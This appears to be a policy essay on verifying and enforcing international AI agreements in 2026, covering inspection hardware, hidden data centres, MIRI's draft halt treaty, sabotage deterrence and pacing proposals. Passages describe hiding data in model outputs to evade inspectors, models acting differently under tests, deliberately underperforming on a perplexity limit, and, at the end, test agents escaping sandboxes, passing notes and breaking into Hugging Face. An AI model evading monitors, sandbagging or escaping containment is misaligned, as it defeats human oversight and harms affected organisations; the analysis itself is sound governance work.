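Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the device. Cankaya and colleagues partly address this with passive splitters, which copy the light in a cable. The developer can then confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are genuine. The device also has to overwrite the unused parts of each message with random numbers, because somebody could hide information there. To generate these, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, which matters because nobody can yet rule out that a capable government has sabotaged a chip.

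The remaining weakness is that the owner could hide messages in the model's answers by exploiting the small differences that inspectors have to tolerate when they repeat a calculation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

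Exactly repeatable calculations would close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software meant to make calculations repeatable with little loss of speed. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of their device but not built it. They think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not stop an owner from using secret results inside the building, for example to help design the next model.

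### Hidden data centres

All these tools work only if the building is known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed AI agreements and verification plans by the problem they address: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips into monitored sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. The proposals focus most on monitored sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

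They are fairly optimistic about the other two problems. If monitoring fails at a known site, inspectors can have its power cut off. New chips are easy to track from the factory because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need.

Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites. This table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the chip speed from the example above.

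| Size in H100 chips | How it would look from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large plant, difficult but not impossible to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building, which satellites can usually spot | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9–10 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 8 years |

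The evidence that satellites can find data centres is thin and comes from one open study. That study's program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100 chips. The program missed all of the smaller ones, but there were only four. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more, though a state could make a site harder to find by disguising it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice.

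Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips are unaccounted for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is far more than a violator would need, although the missing chips are unlikely to be in one place. Their analysis leaves out legal and political obstacles, and how each government would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

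The strictness of the rule matters as much as the quality of the search. One draft treaty to halt AI development would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and the chips in a single container could reach that limit in under ten months.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips under the sea. Undersea cables can easily carry the 150–200 megawatts it would need, and seawater would cool it well. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and they failed about an eighth as often as servers on land.

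Repairs would be the main difficulty for a data centre in a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land fix many such faults by unplugging and cleaning a part, which they could not do inside the capsule. A state could install many spare parts and connections, but this would be expensive and slow.

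An underwater data centre would be hard to find once it was running. In most coastal waters, its heat would warm the surface by less than the temperature naturally varies. Its electrical equipment would hum, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5–20 kilometres to detect it, inside the host state's territorial waters, and wind farms and ships make similar sounds. Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20–30 of those could lay the power cables it would need. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the shipyards that could build the capsules. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

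### Limits on research

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so an agreement that limits only chips gradually loses its effect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether governments could also check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research.

The main difficulty is that research into new AI methods can require very few chips. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

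Two facts make the problem more manageable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which ideas matter. Also, few people can advance the frontier, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, from whistleblowing and international search warrants to sting operations. Some have precedents. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could similarly place auditors inside laboratories.

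One of the most useful measures is for inspectors to examine the code of every large training run at a monitored site for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret team might discover a better algorithm using a few chips, but it would then need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors are watching nearly all the large clusters, the team has almost nowhere to use its discovery at that scale without exposing it.

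That reasoning assumes there are no large hidden sites, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It will get harder as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project now needs chips and rare experts, who might reveal it, but a project in which AI does the research needs only chips and a capable enough model. Scher also warns that governments could use many of these measures for political repression.

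### How ready the tools are

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based measures and found that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least developed. They include counters in the chip that reliably count its operations. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get enough into use. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies. Ansari would therefore settle for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, instead of waiting for hardware that nobody can tamper with.

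*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras straight away.

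These two estimates are compatible with Ansari's, because they assume that governments will let inspectors into data centres. Until the technology matures, inspectors would have to see more for themselves, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security harder. Governments frightened enough to accept intrusive inspections could still reach an agreement.

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The twelve Chinese and Western researchers who wrote it include Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear locks. The paper draws on earlier cooperation between the US and China and discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that outsiders can check. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

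Going by these names, auditors and whistleblowers fit best under oversight, re-running and cryptographic records under proof, and chip features and sensors under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues do not claim that all the methods are ready. They want research both countries can trust, along with tests and talks with officials and companies. The paper gives negotiators a shared set of categories but does not commit either government to anything.

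Chinese and Western writers also agree on some of the details. Dong, in Beijing, wants records that reveal tampering and tests that independent parties can repeat, and points out that cryptography can prove something happened without exposing a model's weights or data. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, likewise recommends letting outsiders check only a narrow set of claims and combining these checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

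It is less clear that better tools would change what governments do. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya attributes the belief that an arms race is inevitable largely to the lack of reliable verification, but reports no clear consensus on how much ready-made tools would affect political decisions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends preparing the tools anyway, partly through official talks with China, so that governments have the option of using them.

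### Where inspectors would need obedient AI

Few checks on how data centres are used require control of AI behaviour. A power meter, for example, works just as well when the model running there is badly aligned. The exceptions are checks that AI systems carry out.

Baker and colleagues compare three ways to examine a developer's models and code. Fixed programs leak almost nothing, but their designers have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up a suspicion, but they remember what they see. AI auditors could do the same, and the parties could erase their memories afterwards. Both governments would have to believe that the AI was competent, could not be fooled and would not protect the system it was inspecting. Until then, they can rely on programs that miss more or people who may leak what they see.

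Whistleblowers may be harder to replace. As developers automate their work, fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require AI systems working as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could train that behaviour away, but the people it asked to do this might report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a few years of work could probably make current models refuse to violate agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with much more capable models. Verification can therefore begin without control of AI behaviour, but it may come to depend on such control if few people still work in AI laboratories.

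### Rules that inspectors cannot check

Checks on data centres would miss most small-scale work. Someone who already has a capable model can run or retrain it on a few machines, and narrow military systems often need little computing power. Even a rule about a very large model can be impossible to check if a small breach would defeat it. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could confirm that 90% of a model's training data obeys a rule, but not necessarily all of it.

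Random checks would have trouble enforcing a ban on dangerous biological data, because filtering works best on facts that appear in few documents. If a developer disguised one record in 100,000, inspectors would need to check about 300,000 records at random for a 95% chance of finding a disguised one.

Any fixed limit on computing power also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^23 in five years. The chips in one container could supply that in 90 days, compared with eight years for 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot keep any particular ability out of reach for ever. They see its role as monitoring the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the abilities spread.

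Passing a test also does not show that a model is safe. Inspectors may be able to prove that they tested the right model with the agreed questions and that neither side cheated, but this does not mean that the questions measure the danger. Scher notes that researchers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

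## Agreements to halt or slow development

Inspectors can check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but nobody can yet prove that the model is safe. Several proposals therefore call for governments or companies to agree now to stop or slow the development of stronger AI, so that researchers have time to learn how to control it.

### A draft treaty to halt AI

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. It contains a draft treaty with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep records and coordinate inspections.

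The treaty limits the computing power used for training. This table shows the limits and how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group anyone could own without registering it, would take to reach each one. The times use MIRI's assumption that the chips run at half their top speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 1 week |
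| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | 1 week to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 10 weeks |

The main limit in MIRI's proposed agreement is on the computing power used to train a model, set at a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another one that large unless the agreement's technical body made an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but it chose computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities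 before training it.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be registered. Chips would count as a group if they are in one place, have fast connections to each other, or work together on one job. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find all such groups on its territory, move them into declared buildings, and report the chips' locations, types, quantity and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

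Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private owners. It would be hard to enforce, however, because small sites are difficult to find. An owner just below the threshold would need two years to train a forbidden new model, but only about ten weeks to exceed the treaty's limit on further training of a strong open-weight model. The rule therefore protects less well against people who improve existing models.

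### The ban on research

Because better algorithms would otherwise erode the limits on computing power, the treaty also restricts research on four subjects:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training over many small sites or to evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Larger training runs could use only methods from an approved list.

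MIRI calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defends those in its proposed treaty as necessary. Its main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would cover many more people than nuclear secrecy did in 1946, and their knowledge is already public. American courts might strike down the ban even if the government had signed the treaty in good faith.

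### Enforcement and the fear that China would cheat

States outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A member that broke the rules could face sanctions, more monitoring or the loss of its hardware. If these measures failed, other members could take "Protective Actions", which might include disrupting the offender's AI projects. Putting the chips in declared buildings would also make it easier to disable them.

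Many people who doubt such treaties expect China to cheat. MIRI assumes that neither the United States nor China will trust the other, and its draft treaty gives both countries inspectors at registered sites, access to all the technical body's information, and asylum for each other's whistleblowers. But a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, where China would have a seat, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, as the United States could block one of an American site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

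The treaty also leaves working chips in place, so a state could expel the inspectors and start training openly. At the chip speed used in the previous section, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the treaty's main limit about seven hours after the inspectors left, and would reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. Other states would have little time to react, although passing the limit would not immediately produce superintelligence. If the members destroyed their chips and chip factories, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild. MIRI considered this but decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI services.

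A state's incentive to cheat on a halt depends on whether it believes it could control superintelligence. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to build it in secret. If its scientists later persuade it that they have solved alignment, it will expect to win the race and survive, and the treaty will no longer serve its interests. Two rival powers are unlikely to become confident of this at the same time. A halt is therefore most stable while both governments think the problem is unsolved, and progress on control could break it.

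MIRI also warns that leaders who suspect a secret project may come to think that leaving the treaty and building superintelligence themselves is less risky than staying in it.

### What would end the halt

MIRI leaves the exact conditions for lifting the halt open, but suggests several:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
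- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI.
- The world has a single, internationally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously.

Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift the restrictions. MIRI thinks the halt could last for decades.

The draft treaty requires control of AI behaviour to end the agreement, but not to begin it. This is consistent but difficult in practice, because researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems the treaty forbids anyone to build. Evidence from weaker models might not apply to stronger ones. The technical body could approve larger training runs for safety evaluations, but every such run would bring the world closer to what the treaty is meant to prevent. Permanently raising the limits would also require the consent of both the United States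 and China, so either could prolong the halt after the other was satisfied.

### Is a halt the right response to the risk?

A treaty written today could set its limits too loosely, if small models turn out to be dangerous, or so tightly that it gives up better medicines and economic growth to avoid a disaster that would never have happened. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous and that its proposed limits are guesses. It chose low limits because limits set too high could be fatal and might be impossible to correct later. Under its proposal, the technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

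MIRI's reasoning rests on the size of the possible loss. It says many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments already take strict precautions in fields such as nuclear power against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good reason to make large sacrifices for safety, but it does not show that a halt would reduce the risk. If the cautious states stopped and a secret project continued, the risk could rise. The 10% figure is also a judgement, and someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000, or who worries mainly about cyberattacks with existing AI, would reasonably choose a different treaty.

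Leicht's objection, that great powers have little incentive to make such agreements in advance, seems correct for now. Even MIRI says neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to agree to a halt. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). MIRI proposes preparing the text in advance and introducing it in stages, beginning with measures that build confidence and exchange information. Arms control has often developed this way. But states accepted a partial ban on nuclear tests because they could keep most of what they wanted, whereas the last stage of this treaty would require them to give up the race altogether.

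### The closing window

MIRI's strongest reply to those who would wait is that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI. Its argument has three parts.

The first concerns algorithms. The previous section assumed that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, but MIRI cites a historical fall of about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 16 unregistered chips could produce in a week an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP now. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers and eventually ordinary ones, which MIRI thinks would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

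Chips are also spreading, and governments may start to hide them if they come to see superintelligence as militarily valuable. In 2025, MIRI thought that governments probably did not yet have large secret data centres.

The third part concerns what AI can already do. The treaty restricts training but lets people keep using existing models. This makes sense only while those models can do little to help build their successors. Once they can do more, inspectors also have to check what each model is working on, which is far more intrusive than measuring the size of a training run. MIRI wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to be a problem.

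That assumption held for about a year. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The models could not yet build their successors without people. But a halt now that limited only training would leave developers with models that already speed up research, including research on methods the treaty would ban.

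Waiting could give engineers time to finish the secure chips described in the previous section, and an alarming accident in the meantime might make governments more willing to sign. But the task would also become harder, and nobody knows whether these improvements would outpace the difficulty. The argument does count against the claim that control must come first. If states wait to negotiate until they can control advanced AI, and the chance for an agreement passes before alignment is solved, they may get neither control nor an agreement.

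A state that stopped alone would gain little time. MIRI estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looks likely to give its owner control over everyone else. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

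Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to sabotage a rival's rush to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate everyone else, perhaps by finding their nuclear submarines or stopping their missiles. Other states could interfere secretly, by degrading the training of a model, or openly, by attacking a data centre. A state that knows its project would fail has no reason to begin it. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is fairly easy and that the major powers are already in this situation.

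Even if one state solved alignment, its rivals would still fear domination. Mutual deterrence through the threat of sabotage requires only good intelligence about rival projects and reliable means of damaging them, not control of AI behaviour.

The weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that the rival must both notice a project and stop it. In the first section's invented example, a state had to face at least a 40% chance of failure to be deterred from cheating. Here, the chance of failure is the chance that the rival notices the project multiplied by the chance that sabotage then stops it. If spies detect 80% of projects and sabotage works half the time, the chance of failure is exactly 40%. If sabotage works only 40% of the time, the chance of failure drops to 32%, and the state will take the risk.

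Rivals would have to find hidden sites, notice new algorithms and recognise when a known project becomes dangerous. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because a nuclear attack is easy to recognise, whereas AI research advances in small steps and a rival would have to decide which one justifies an act of war.

Sabotage also tends to delay projects rather than end them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on to install many more. An AI developer could likewise resume work after sabotage if it kept copies of its model elsewhere.

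The threat may also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, but this plan relies on threatening to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. A government that expects sabotage will hide its data centres, protect them like military bases or place them near cities, and it might treat a strike on them as the start of a wider war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum feared preventive war for similar reasons.

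Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these problems. They recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. They also say that defining when a state should act, monitoring rival projects and keeping verification up to date have no purely technical solution. A state that followed this advice would exchange information about data centres and agree on limits with its rivals, so the plan would come to resemble an arms control agreement with a harsh penalty. MIRI's treaty relies on a similar penalty when everything else fails. The plans differ most in what they offer a state that restrains itself. The treaty sets conditions under which development could resume, whereas deterrence by sabotage gives a state no way to earn permission to go further.

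### Pacing instead of stopping

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. They say their employers may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now. One signer commented that pacing development would work only if governments did it internationally, and that doing it badly could make matters worse.

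In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. According to WLRN, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five parts:

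- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it, using it internally or selling it.
- Government agencies or approved independent organisations would test models and could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a strong new model to help build the next one.
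- Regulators could stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability if their safeguards were not good enough.

Amodei rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and delay its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

The wait is meant to stop a feedback loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next, so the time between models keeps shrinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model takes the same amount of work, the first takes 180 days, and every new model doubles the speed of research once the company may use it. The table shows the day the company would finish each model.

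| Waiting period | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 270 | 315 | 338 | 349 |
| 14 days | 180 | 277 | 329 | 359 | 377 |
| 60 days | 180 | 300 | 375 | 420 | 450 |
| 90 days | 180 | 315 | 405 | 450 | 495 |

Without a wait, the fifth model arrives 11 days after the fourth, which leaves people almost no time to examine either. A 90-day wait increases the gap to 45 days and delays the fifth model by about five months. The pace still accelerates, but more slowly. A company that waited alone would fall far behind. With a 90-day wait, it would have finished only its second model by day 349, when a rival that did not wait would have finished its fifth.

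Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. These steps show that a company can slow down without an agreement, but they are small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites AI Futures Project forecasters, who estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

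Lifland's larger objection is that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He names MIRI's treaty as one possible deal. He would have the United States resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Amodei supports coordination with China, but he also wants to keep export controls on chips, and most of his November plan concerns American law.

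Others doubt that a company should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for market share makes a disaster more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed everyone could protect the leader's position. This is a reason to be suspicious of the details of Amodei's plan, but a weaker objection to his principles, since he asks for a regulator that could also block Anthropic's models.

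The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts it has enough force. He thinks a company could easily mislead regulators in its risk assessments, and that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full access the companies promised. He also notes that Amodei's argument about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one side, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone.

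### Measuring the pace by perplexity

A rule based on a model's capability requires a way to measure that capability. On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time. To pass a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The measure they suggest, perplexity, comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

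Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that could come next. If it gave the tokens that really appeared the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*_N, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The product is 1/128, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.4 equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit would set the lowest score a model may reach.

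Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It is a single number that does not depend on a list of exam questions, which models often master within a year or two. A company can also estimate it before training a model, because researchers have known since 2020 that prediction improves smoothly with model size, data and computing power. By contrast, MIRI could find no reliable way to predict specific abilities in advance.

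Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, one of the researchers who established that pattern, published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work with OpenAI but raised three objections to the measure.

He argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, a developer can greatly improve an agent by giving it better tools, more time to reason, or practice at finishing tasks, none of which necessarily makes it better at predicting the next word.

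Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Companies normally want to score well on tests, but under this rule they would want to score badly. A company could train a model to predict ordinary text slightly worse without harming the abilities that customers pay for. An inspector would need to know how well the model could have predicted the passage, as well as how well it did.

His third objection is that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because progress made that way would count for little under the rule. Christiano's evidence, described earlier, is that training for high scores teaches models to cheat. A limit on perplexity could therefore slow one kind of progress while encouraging another that makes models harder to control. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer other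 rules, but these objections do not depend on its motives. Combined limits on perplexity, computing power and results on practical tasks would be harder to evade, but would lead to more disputes about whether a company had reached them.

### Control as the condition for going further

Most of these plans require control of advanced AI for whatever follows an agreement, but none require it before the agreement itself.

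| Proposal | What it restricts | What would allow development to go further |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Nearly all large training runs | Years of success in alignment, agreement among experts, and controls on misuse and spread |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Projects that threaten to give one state dominance | Nothing |
| Amodei's law | Models above set levels of ability | Safeguards that match the model's abilities |
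| OpenAI's limits | Models that exceed human ability by more than an agreed amount | Evidence of adequate safeguards |

Somebody has to judge the evidence about a model's safety, and researchers do not yet have a method that experts accept as conclusive. The effect of a rule then depends on who carries the burden of proof. If a company must prove that its model is safe, a plan to slow development becomes a halt, because nobody can prove this. If the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, the company can usually continue. Two laws that both require "adequate safeguards" could therefore have opposite effects. Rival governments would also have to accept each other's judgements, which is harder than counting chips, because each would suspect the other of being lenient with its own companies.

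### What American law would allow

A government can promise to slow AI development only if it can make its companies obey. The US government has little legal power to do this, and several members of Congress have proposed bills to change that. WLRN describes the bills from July to September 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, covers a later group. None of the bills is law.

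| Bill | What the government could require or do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and risk assessments of AI developers. The July version would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of advanced AI must keep a way to suspend their systems or shut them down |
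| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft for discussion) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause unintentionally to outsiders, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A permanent ban on developing or releasing superintelligence |

The sponsors have since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version sets no binding national safety standards. Like the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Amodei and the employees want the government to be able to control the pace of development, but only the SAFE AI Act would give it direct power to do so. Most of that act's measures would not start for 18 months, and only one Republican supports it.

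The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the closest to MIRI's treaty, but it bans superintelligence without limiting computing power. WLRN quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people. Companies and the government would argue about which human abilities count under the first part of that definition, and today's models already exceed most people at many of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar renewed his call for a ban the evening Amodei published his plan, saying that "laws are better" than blog posts.

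The AI Kill Switch Act is the only one of these bills mainly meant to make companies control how their systems behave, since it requires them to be able to stop those systems. A company could comply by cutting off its own servers, but that would not stop copies of open-weight models or an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere.

The government can negotiate with other countries before Congress passes such a law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and in 1998 passed the law that applied it to American companies. The order mattered little then, because the chemical industry supported the treaty. Amodei, Altman and other heads of AI companies have also asked for limits, but President Trump has dismissed their request, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

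## The declarations and talks of autumn 2026

While Congress debated its bills, governments made promises to each other about AI. Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, there were two declarations, a plan for talks between Washington and Beijing, an accord between the White House and six companies, an understanding between two presidents, and an appeal from the head of the United Nations. Governments acted largely because control had failed in July, when AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and into another company's computers, though no person had told them to.

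### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in began with a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran the test on several models with reduced safeguards to see their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. These had no internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an OpenAI server that downloaded software packages from the internet.

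OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the main events:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on Artifactory, which becomes a message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet by making Artifactory send requests for it |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilds it, and agents regain internet access the same day |
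| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Other reports give different dates. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which relies on an account of a conference talk by OpenAI executives, dates the first signs to 7 May and the entry into Hugging Face's servers to 9 July. In OpenAI's later account, an agent took over an application on Modal, another cloud company, on 9 July, which may explain the difference. OpenAI's dates are probably more reliable because it published them after a longer investigation with outside advisers.

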